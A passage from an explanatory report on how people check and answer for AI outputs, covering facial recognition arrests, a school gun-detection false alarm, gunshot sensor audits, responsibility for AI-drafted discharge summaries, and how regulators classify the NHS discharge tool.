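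This check seems to have worked in Western Australia. According to Infobae, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers arrested none of the nine people whom the system wrongly flagged, and that each case ended in a conversation. That is encouraging, but nine cases are too few to show that such arrests are rare. If officers arrested a quarter of wrongly flagged people, there would be about a one in 13 chance of no arrests in the first nine cases. The nine people also had to account for themselves to police because of a computer's mistake, which Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre regards as a real harm even when it goes no further.

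**Investigators look for independent evidence** that the person did what the police suspect. If there is a warrant for someone's arrest, a court has already considered that question, and officers only have to confirm the person's identity. When investigators search a database for the face of an unknown burglar, nobody has yet considered whether the person it matches committed the burglary.

Identity checks protect people from mistaken matches in live facial recognition, but give almost no protection in retrospective facial recognition. Officers who arrive at a suspect's door already know his name, because it was attached to the photograph the software picked out. He will give the same name and his passport will confirm it, but nobody has established that he is the man in the footage, and no identity document can show that.

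### Why a second look at the same picture is weak

In Britain, investigators mostly search the Police National Database, which according to POST holds more than 16.5 million facial records. That is about 4,000 times the size of the Western Australian watchlist. The software lists the most similar faces, and a trained operator compares them with the image from the scene. According to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the investigating officer then reviews the match alongside the other evidence.

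This comparison can mislead because the software picks the faces that look most like the burglar. Suppose that one person in a million looks enough like him to fool a careful observer. A database of 16.5 million faces would then contain about 16 such people, and the software is very good at finding them. If the burglar is not in the database, the operator will be looking at the closest lookalikes the police have on file. A resemblance this close would be good evidence if the face had been picked at random, but it is much weaker evidence when the software has searched millions of faces to find it.

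An operator's approval is weaker evidence that a match is right when the wrong matches are lookalikes rather than random strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the matches reaching an operator are correct and that she confirms 90% of those. If the wrong matches were random strangers, she might confirm only 1% of them, and a match she approved would be right about 99% of the time. If the wrong matches are lookalikes and she confirms 40% of them, a match she approved would be right only about 69% of the time. A second operator who finds the same lookalike convincing will add very little, which limits the value of the EU AI Act's two-person rule when both people see only the two faces.

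Experiments support this worry. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates that face recognition software had selected from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. A group of highly trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so skill helps, but years on the job alone do not seem to produce it.

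An alert shows the operator one face with a score beside it, so she starts with the software's conclusion and looks for reasons to agree or disagree. A fairer design would hide the score and first show her only the image from the scene, so that she could write down its distinctive features. She would then see the software's candidate among several similar faces in random order and say which, if any, was the same person. This takes longer, so it is practical for investigating last week's burglary but not for checking an alert while the person is walking past a camera van.

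A written explanation from the software is not enough to verify an alert. For an operator watching patrol video, a language model might generate the description "the man is holding a dark object consistent with a handgun". The description is based on the same image, so if the model has misidentified a telephone as a gun, the description will be wrong too. The explanation can still help if it directs the operator to the part of the frame she should examine.

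A human witness may not be independent either. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop camera. They had sought confirmation by putting his picture in a photographic line-up. The person who picked him out worked for a security contractor and had not seen the theft. She had only watched the same video, so her identification was not separate evidence. In settling Williams's lawsuit, Detroit later agreed to stop making arrests based on a line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search.

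### What inspectors found in British police forces

British forces make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises a November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, on how forces use the results. Inspectors consider the technology valuable when officers use it properly, partly because it reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. But they found some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

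The report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, describes a match as "intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence here means a lead that helps investigators decide where to look next. Inspectors found that, in a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action as a result.

A survey of 779 Police National Database users by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police in England and Wales, suggests that misunderstanding is common. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition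 in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the results may overstate or understate how much users know. The investigators who receive results from these users have probably had less training.

Supervisors would have trouble noticing the problem. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their facial recognition records. According to LBC's figures for the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited 1% and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 had sent incomplete information or none. So 31 of the 43 could not show they had done even this small check.

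The software also makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm behind the national database. At one of the settings it examined, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of cases for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. If half of all searches concern someone in the database, and the software finds nine in ten of them, about one match in 2,000 would be wrong for white suspects and about one in 23 for Asian suspects. An operator who trusts every match equally will therefore make more mistakes about Asian and Black people, even if she has no prejudice.

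Biometric Update reports that police leaders raised the threshold for a match after the laboratory's findings in 2024, which reduced both false matches and successful ones. They told chief constables about the change in November that year, and lowered the threshold again the same month because forces complained about the effect on their work. There is a case for a lower threshold only if officers treat every match as a lead and investigate it, and the inspectors found that some do not.

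The inspection could not establish whether this bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Forces often keep poor records of how they use the searches, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there were none.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, a city he said he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition had matched footage of the burglar to a custody photograph of Choudhury, which the police held from an earlier arrest that had not led to a charge. Police kept him in custody for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance. Choudhury said that the man in the footage looked much younger than he did.

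Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but said that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. The force evidently meant to reassure people that the computer did not make the decision, but the visual assessment was what went wrong. Officers compared two pictures that software had selected for their similarity, already knowing the software's answer, and took a man from his home because they agreed with it.

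The police had no need to hurry, because the burglary was over and they knew where Choudhury lived. They could have asked him where he had been that day, or looked for evidence that he had been in Milton Keynes, such as a fingerprint or a phone record. A colleague who had not heard about the match could have compared the man in the footage with several photographs, including a recent one of Choudhury. Most of these enquiries would have taken the police less than the nine hours he spent in custody.

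### Kenwood High School

Reviewers have much less time to check a weapon alert, because someone with a real gun at a school could kill within a minute. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating a packet of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun detection software.

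News reports have given the impression both that a human reviewer confirmed the gun and that a human reviewer dismissed it. The two statements are about different people. The principal's letter to families, the police department's statement and Omnilert's own account fit together as follows:

1. The software flagged the object in Allen's hands as a possible gun.
2. Omnilert's review team looked at the image, treated it as a credible alert, and passed it to the school district's safety team.
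3. The district's safety team reviewed the alert, found that there was no weapon and cancelled it.
4. The principal, Katie Smith, had also received the alert. Apparently without realising that the safety team had cancelled it, she reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school.
5. The resource officer asked the local police precinct for support.
6. Officers responded to what their department described as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

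Allen said that about 20 minutes after he finished eating, a line of police cars arrived and officers came towards him with their guns drawn. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon and showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

The district's reviewer looked at the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the cancellation had no effect on what the officers did. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had "functioned as intended", and the school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program had signalled an alert for people to examine, as it was supposed to. Both statements are true in a narrow sense, but the review did not achieve its purpose, which is to stop armed officers from confronting a child who has no gun.

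The first fault was that the alert reached the principal directly, while the correction either didn't reach her or didn't catch her attention. A safer design would send alerts to the reviewer alone and tell the principal only after the review, or would replace the alert on her screen with a correction she could not miss. Waiting for the review would have caused only a short delay here, since Omnilert says it passed on the image within seconds and the principal wrote in her letter that the safety team reviewed it quickly. Because any delay could be deadly in a real shooting, a school could also set a limit, so that the alert goes to the principal anyway if nobody has reviewed it within, say, 30 seconds.

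The second fault was in the wording. The original alert was for a possible gun in a picture, but the message that reached the patrol officers was about a person with a weapon. The department's description of the call doesn't mention a camera or any doubt. Officers who expect a gun will draw their own, which puts a teenager who reaches for his pocket in great danger. A dispatcher could have told them, "Camera software flagged a possible gun. School security has looked at the image and sees no weapon." Sending them the picture would have been better still.

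In 20 minutes, someone without special expertise could have prevented this by looking at the live camera again or phoning the safety team. Drills may help more than better software if they include a cancelled alert. If every alert in a drill turns out to be real, staff learn to pass alerts on quickly but get no practice at stopping one.

### Audits of gunshot sensors

Auditors have found it hard to say how often gunshot alerts are right. SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter, based on a study it commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics. A 2024 audit of the system by New York City's Comptroller found that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 13% of them as shootings. The figure in Chicago's earlier audit was 9%.

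These figures differ because the auditors counted different things. The 97% figure depends on police departments reporting mistakes. If an officer finds an empty street and nobody reports an error to the company, the alert counts as correct. The 13% figure counts an alert as confirmed only if officers find evidence, such as a cartridge case, a witness or a wounded person. A real shot leaves none of these if the shooter used a revolver, which keeps its cases, and everyone ran away. The first method therefore tends to overstate accuracy and the second to understate it, and the true rate could be almost anywhere in between.

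A better audit would use sounds whose cause is known. Police could safely fire guns at recorded times and places, set off fireworks at others, and see how SoundThinking's employees, unaware of the test, classified each sound. This would measure missed shots as well as false alarms. Repeating the test across a city would be expensive, and shots into a sand trap may not sound like shots in an alley, but even a small test would be more informative than either of the figures above.

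The low confirmation rate is the more useful figure for the responding officer because it describes what she is likely to find, which after most alerts is nothing. The people she meets near the spot will mostly have had nothing to do with a shooting. Chicago's inspector general found reports in which officers cited the frequency of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. That is much worse than relying on a single alert. If most alerts in a district lead to nothing, their number mainly reflects where the city put the microphones and how noisy the streets are, yet it could make everyone who lives there look more suspicious.

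### A test for acting on an alert

In all of these cases, an officer can ask what evidence would justify the action without the alert. That evidence has to be independent, meaning it would probably have come out differently if the alert were wrong. A fingerprint at the scene is independent because an innocent lookalike would not have left it, but a colleague's opinion of the same two photographs is not, because the lookalike would have fooled the colleague too.

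| Alert | Evidence apart from the alert | What that evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|
| A live match to a man with an arrest warrant | A current warrant, and documents showing that he is the man it names | Arrest |
| The live match in the constructed station case | A man walking home from work | Nothing |
| The retrospective match to Alvi Choudhury | None that the police have described | Nothing |
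| The weapon alert at Kenwood | A boy eating outside his school | Nothing |
| A gunshot alert | Cartridge cases, a witness or a wounded person, if officers find them | A criminal investigation |

One objection to this test is that alerts would be useless if officers could act only when they already had enough evidence. An alert is often the first sign police get that something is wrong, and a school that waited for a witness to confirm every gun would sometimes act too late.

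Officers should have to meet the test before they use force or compulsion, but not before they look into an alert. An alert alone can be a good enough reason to watch the live camera, drive to the street, ask someone's name or open a file on a possible suspect. Each of these steps places little burden on an innocent person and can produce the independent evidence that the alert lacks. Handcuffs, a search or a night in a cell require more than an alert. In Western Australia, the nine people wrongly flagged by the system each lost only a few minutes, because officers used the alert as a reason to start a conversation and went no further when the answers did not match the alert.

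Emergencies need an exception, because officers who believe someone is about to shoot cannot stop to collect documents. They can still ask what a person has seen firsthand and whether anyone has already dismissed the alert, and asking about a dismissal would have been a sufficient check at Kenwood.

Where there is time, the investigator should write down her evidence before the arrest. In many retrospective cases, an accurate entry would be "Facial recognition match, confirmed by visual comparison", and a supervisor who read it would see that the only evidence was the picture.

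## Who is responsible when a person approves what AI prepared

In the constructed discharge case, a doctor approved a summary that left out the date for restarting apixaban, and the patient later had a stroke. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the stroke, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who must explain it. Much of the disagreement about AI and responsibility comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all four.

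### Four questions about one stroke

Several people and the software contributed to the stroke. The model omitted the date, the doctor approved the draft, and the GP did not ask when a patient with an irregular heartbeat should restart her blood thinner. If any of these had gone differently, the woman would probably have been taking apixaban in April. She might still have had the stroke, because blood thinners prevent most but not all strokes of this kind.

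The doctor who signed the summary was responsible for checking it. The hospital's duties included testing the tool before using it and giving doctors time to check its drafts. The specialist recorded the restart date, as required.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. If the doctor had ten minutes for each letter and never opened the medicines list, she deserves much of the blame. If she had only two minutes, and the hospital's managers had ignored an audit showing that drafts often left out the dates for restarting medicines, the managers deserve more blame than she does, even though she signed the letter in both cases.

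The hospital owes the family an explanation, whoever is to blame. A chief executive who joined after the stroke would have done nothing wrong, but would still have to answer their questions. The doctor could explain why she approved the draft, but not why the model left out the date. The hospital would probably need the developer's help to find that out.

### What medical bodies expect of the person who signs

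Medical regulators hold doctors responsible for their decisions whether or not software helped make them. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, holds them "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI", according to guidance quoted by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also makes doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions.

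The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. The main rule in its 2024 paper, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, is that physicians who choose to use AI "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI’s recommendations", as quoted in HealthITAnalytics' *Federation of State Medical Boards publishes AI governance best practices*. They should also document why they followed or rejected the advice. According to *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*, physicians need a reasonable interpretation of the output even when nobody can see how the algorithm produced it.

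The FSMB wants boards to scrutinise tools more closely as they come nearer to practising medicine. JD Supra reports that the federation puts administrative tasks at the low end of the scale and clinical decision support at the high end. A drafted discharge summary is hard to place because, although it is paperwork, a GP who reads "apixaban stopped" will treat it as a decision about treatment.

The word "choose" also fits poorly when a hospital puts an AI draft into every patient's file, because the doctor has little choice. Law360 reports that under the FSMB's guidance, responsibility stays with the doctor even if the hospital supplied the AI.

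*AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional association with no power to discipline anyone, wants physicians to review and validate AI outputs and to be full partners at every stage of a tool's life. This is fairer than asking them only to review outputs, because doctors who helped choose and test a tool would know more about where it fails.

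None of these bodies quite says that the signer is responsible for everything. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* states that developers, employers and doctors who created, tested or updated a tool remain responsible for that work once it is in use. But the GMC cannot sanction software companies, and American boards cannot regulate AI directly, so when a complaint arrives, the doctor is usually the only person involved whom the regulator can discipline.

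There are good arguments for holding the signer fully responsible. The patient knows whom to ask, and someone who expects to answer for a letter has a reason to read it properly. Digital Health's *GMC study reveals doctors’ views on the use of AI in medicine* (2025) reports that many of the doctors interviewed felt confident about overriding AI and said they remained ultimately responsible for the patient. In an earlier survey of nearly 1,000 doctors by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, only 1% said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

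That 1% is only partly reassuring, because a doctor's willingness to overrule the software protects patients only when the doctor notices a reason to do so. The doctor in the apixaban case never disagreed with the draft, because nothing in it looked wrong.

Regulators have little experience applying their rules to AI. Patient Safety Learning reports that the GMC received six AI-related complaints, involving five doctors, in the first half of 2026. Two complaints from 2025 had led to investigations, one of which was still open. In May 2026, the FSMB set up a group to recommend how boards should treat AI that performs clinical work with little or no supervision by a physician (FSMB, 2026). A rule that holds the signer responsible does not cover such work, because nobody signs it.

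### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary product hands control to the user along with the instructions, and responsibility follows control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that responsibility can't be assigned this way for machines that keep learning after they are sold. In one of his examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting.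 The owner did not tell the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility for what they do.

Matthias considers human checking in a footnote and calls it the "trivial solution". His example is software that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist, so no expert there can verify the results. He adds that if every machine could have a controlling expert, nobody would need the machine.

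That goes too far for discharge summaries, because a doctor is available and checking a letter can take less time than writing one. But he has a point about omissions, because a doctor who reads enough of the record to find every missing fact has done much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

Drafting tools also differ from his lift in that many do not learn from each patient and change only when the developer updates them. A hospital can measure how many letters leave out a restart date, even though nobody can predict which ones will. Its managers therefore know enough to be at fault if they use a bad tool without protecting patients from its errors.

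Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even though he could not foresee those particular deaths. They also argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, which have different causes and need different remedies. The table applies their categories to the two constructed cases.

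| Gap | What is missing | Example | One way to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A restart date disappears in a way that nobody could have foreseen | Test for omissions before using the tool |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's decisions to other people | The doctor cannot tell the family why the date was missing | Show her which notes the model received |
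| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | Officers release the passer-by without mentioning the computer match | Tell him about the match and how to complain |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the means to carry it out | An engineer treats missing facts as the doctor's problem | Send him the hospital's error reports and require a response |

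Some philosophers find the gap in blame tolerable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable care, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object to letting engineers alone decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer might believe it had done all it could about omissions, while patients who knew the figures would disagree.

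Their own proposal includes a condition called tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what the system can and cannot do, and recognise that they may have to answer for what it does. The apixaban case could easily fail this condition. The developer's engineers understand the model but have never seen the ward, and the doctor does not know which notes the model receives. A hospital could appoint a clinician who understands both the model and the ward. But the condition does not specify how much that person must understand, and the letter would still be missing the date even with such a person on the staff.

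### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

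Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

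The same thing happened faster after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a person, and its built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Yet within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash, so she bore some blame. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a car that mostly drove itself.

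Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had worked on the accidents for months before the press reported them. Operators are therefore more likely to become crumple zones when an accident becomes public immediately and they appear to have been able to stop it.

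On that reasoning, a doctor might expect fairer treatment than a police officer, because harm from a discharge letter often emerges slowly and in private. But her name is on the letter, and anyone who finds the restart date in the notes will think she could have found it too. The police can also create a crumple zone with a press statement. When Thames Valley Police attributed the arrest of Alvi Choudhury to officers' own visual assessment, the statement drew attention away from the software that had selected his photograph.

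*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar danger in medicine. A "liability sink" is a clinician who absorbs legal liability for AI advice she could not properly assess, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat from a machine. Tom Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests.

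The paper traces the problem to a common design in which software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it. The clinician may not know, for example, that a diabetes tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If the patient comes to harm, it is easier to bring a claim against the clinician than against the developer, for legal reasons that a later section covers. Even if her employer pays, the claim usually depends on a finding that she was at fault. Clinicians may also suffer depression or anxiety after harming a patient. Some recover partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult when nobody can explain it.

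Lawton and colleagues suggest designs that let the clinician do more than accept or reject the AI's output. A diabetes tool could predict the results of each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. For discharge summaries, software could list each stopped medicine beside the notes that mention it, and the doctor could write the restart instruction herself. She would still be liable for mistakes, but she would have understood and made the decision. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, by MDDUS, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, also argues that AI should not transfer new risks to them.

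These arguments show how unfair blame can arise, but not how often it does. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, and Lawton and colleagues are mostly predicting. The complaints to the GMC are too few to settle whether they are right.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Critics of blaming the signer often appeal to the principle that responsibility should follow control. Applied to discharge summaries, the argument goes as follows:

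1. People deserve blame for harm only to the extent that they could have controlled it.
2. A doctor who signs an AI draft has little control over the errors in it.
3. The hospital and the developer have much more control over those errors.
4. The hospital and the developer therefore deserve most of the blame for errors that the doctor misses.

The principle that blame requires control is mostly sound. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician if the vehicle fell into a hole. But people can be at fault for giving up control. Lack of time does not fully excuse a doctor who signs thirty summaries in half an hour every evening and never tells anyone that this is unsafe. The principle also applies only to blame, so the new chief executive still has to explain the letter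 despite having had no control over it.

How much control the doctor has depends on the type of error. She has little control over many omissions, because they are much harder to find, but that is not true of most wrong doses.

The hospital and the developer control how often errors happen, but not which patients they affect. In the earlier calculation, a checklist halved the omissions that reached GPs. If managers knew this and refused to introduce one, they would be to blame for about half of those omissions. Nobody could be sure that the missing restart date was among that half, though on those figures there is an even chance.

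The argument is therefore strongest when the doctor had no time to find an omission that the hospital had good reason to expect. It fails when the doctor had enough time but didn't open the medicines chart.

When several people share control, nobody can divide the blame precisely, but the shares don't have to add up to 100%. If a doctor and a pharmacist both skip an allergy check, each is fully to blame for skipping it, and neither can use the other as an excuse. Similarly, evidence against the hospital does not automatically clear the doctor.

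Defenders of the signer's responsibility reply that she could have refused to sign. Refusing might not have taken her much more time, since the Stanford pilot found no significant time saving from AI drafts. But nothing in this draft gave her a reason to refuse it, and it would have been odd to refuse every draft from a tool that her employer had bought. She is blameworthy for not refusing if she ignored a warning sign or skipped a check that she had time for. Otherwise, the power to refuse doesn't make her blameworthy.

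The most serious objection is practical. When several parties share responsibility, the doctor can blame the software, the developer can blame the hospital's settings, and the hospital can blame the doctor who signed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse. If the signer must answer for everything, the family at least has one person to hold responsible.

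A hospital can give families a named person to answer their questions without deciding in advance who is to blame. It could appoint one senior clinician to explain any harm involving the drafting tool, with access to the records and a deadline for replying to the family. She would have to report what the doctor, the managers and the developer each did, and what the hospital had changed since. Britain's National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare also favours a shared-responsibility model, which the next section covers.

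The philosophers Nyholm and Lang, with a colleague, go further and propose that those involved in healthcare AI voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm even when they are not strictly to blame. This could work well when the remedy is an apology or a change in practice, but it is a weak safeguard when money is at stake, because the company with the most to lose can decline.

### The Annie case

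A case from London shows how much a single explanation can leave out. Nolan (2025) reported it in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, an article for *Fortune*, which had seen the patient's records.

A healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He did not have diabetes and assumed the letter was a clerical mistake. The next day he had a routine blood test, and the nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked at his records together and found summaries written by AI.

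He then requested his full record. An entry labelled "generated by Annie AI" dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from the previous year, and it listed medicines with doses. None of this was true of him, and the entry did not mention tonsillitis. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

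Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at GP practices. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A staff member who summarised documents had noticed the mistakes and started correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Noble stressed that a human has to review every document before the practice files it. Anima Health did not answer *Fortune*'s questions.

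The staff member who reviewed the summary could have prevented the harm by saving the right version. Failing to do so was a real error, but a small one, and it came after the difficult part of the job, which was reading the summary, recognising that it was wrong and starting to fix it. As at Kenwood High School, the person checking was right, but the correction was lost.

Anima Health could have prevented far more errors than the reviewer could, because a safeguard in the software would have protected patients at every practice using it, while a more careful reviewer would have protected only those at her own. A simple program could have looked up the hospital's address and found that it did not exist. Another could have checked whether the word "diabetes" appeared in the source document. The software could also have warned a reviewer who had started making corrections that she was about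 to save the uncorrected text.

The practice could have required a second confirmation, such as a matching blood test for diabetes, before a new long-term illness entered anyone's record. It could also have given the reviewer a quieter place to work. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects GP practices in England, expects practices that use AI to have good clinical governance, according to its *GP mythbuster 109*. The screening service had much less opportunity to help because it has to rely on the diagnoses that practices record.

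The patient and the nurse found the mistake only because he had a blood test the next day. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never have noticed it. A false record of heart disease and daily medicines could have misled a doctor treating the patient in an emergency.

"Human error" fairly describes the last step, but it does not explain why the software produced false illnesses for a patient. The case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because the reviewer had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island and was not publicly named. The larger failure was in accountability, because the one company that could have explained the false illnesses said nothing. The claim that the error was a "one-off" also needs evidence. The practice could have searched its other records for "Health Hospital" in a few minutes, but Nolan's article does not mention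 that anyone did.

### Records that make an explanation possible

The man in London could trace the false diagnosis because the entry was labeled as AI-written, but the GP in the apixaban case has no such label. To find out what went wrong with an approved document, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a recent update introduced the error |
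| The exact notes the model received | Whether the specialist's note reached it |
| The unedited draft | Whether the error came from the model or from a person |
| Every edit and the version finally saved | Whether someone made a correction that then got lost |
| Time spent and sources opened | Whether the reviewer could have checked the facts |
| Reasons for accepting or rejecting the output | What the reviewer was thinking at the time |
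| The reviewer's workload that day | Whether she had time to do better |

For a face alert, the equivalents are both pictures, the similarity score, the threshold, the watchlist as it stood that day, and the operator's decision.

Doctors can record some of this themselves. Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from another organisation that defends doctors, offers a scheme called RECORDS for noting the clinical reasoning, AI's role and the clinician's decision. The hospital's computer system has to store the rest automatically, since a doctor is unlikely to know which version of the model wrote her draft. The system should also keep the draft, because running the model again later may produce different text, and the developer may have withdrawn that version.

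Records can also make unfair blame easier. A log showing that the doctor spent 40 seconds on the letter makes her look careless if no other record shows that she had eleven patients waiting and no colleague to help. If the hospital stores the time she spent but not her workload, it collects evidence against her without recording how its own staffing may have contributed.

A doctor who has to justify every approval in writing will soon be typing "reviewed, agree" twenty times a day. If she has to give reasons only when she rejects a draft, approving it becomes the easier choice. The hospital could instead ask for a one-sentence explanation for a random sample of both approvals and rejections, and have someone read the explanations.

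## How regulators treat AI discharge tools

Regulators first have to decide whether a discharge tool is a medical device. If it is, the developer must meet legal safety requirements before supplying it and report serious incidents afterwards. Otherwise, the hospital and the doctor who signs the discharge letter do most of the work of keeping it safe.

British, American and European law all define a medical device by its intended purpose, which must be medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. That purpose is largely what the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and advertising, so a company's choice of words can affect which rules it has to follow. For example, a program that "drafts a letter from the patient's notes for a doctor to edit" sounds like office software, but the same program has a medical purpose if the company says it "finds stopped medicines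 and advises when to restart them".

Regulators also consider whether a clinician can review the output before it affects a patient. American law makes this a condition of one exemption, and the British regulator mentions it when describing software it does not regulate.

### The NHS discharge summary tool

Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used the NHS's AI-Assisted Discharge Summary tool since August 2025. The NHS plans to offer it nationally through the Federated Data Platform, its shared system for health data. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) describes a September 2025 demonstration to the platform's Check and Challenge Group, which includes the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Members asked whether the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had classified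 the tool as a medical device. The platform's team replied that discussions with the agency were continuing.

The group also worried that drafts might lose clinically relevant information. The team answered that the tool supports clinical judgement and includes several validation steps to reduce this loss. One member questioned the use of patients' data to test the tool. Hospitals can generally use a patient's record to treat that patient, but testing and retesting a product is not clearly part of anyone's treatment.

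Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the RCGP, asked for an independent evaluation showing that any such tool is at least as safe and effective as the current process. She wanted tests in varied and high-pressure settings and full publication of the results. GPs have good reason to ask, because when a discharge letter leaves out information, they have to treat the patient without it. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had received assurances that a human would sign off each summary, but remained concerned about the speed of the rollout.

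In April 2026, Jonathan Orritt of NHS England demonstrated the tool at a trade show. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that it was by then a Class I medical device and had spread to a second trust, Central and North West London, which mainly runs mental health and community services. The practitioner responsible for the patient must review each document in full. A GP may need different facts after a psychiatric stay than after an operation, so good results at the first trust would not prove that the tool is safe at the second.

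Class I is the lowest-risk class. In Britain, manufacturers of most Class I devices declare that their own products meet the requirements and register them with the MHRA, and no independent body examines the evidence first. The tool's Class I status therefore does not provide the independent evaluation that the RCGP wants, but it does make NHS England legally answerable as the manufacturer. Orritt said this was the first AI medical device for which NHS England had taken that role. NHS England also issues the clinical safety standards that English hospitals and their software suppliers must follow, so it now supplies a product under its own standards.

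According to Orritt, language models from outside companies, Claude and ChatGPT, write parts of the summary. NHS England therefore has to find out whether a new version of either model omits more facts than the last.

### Voice tools that the MHRA does not regulate

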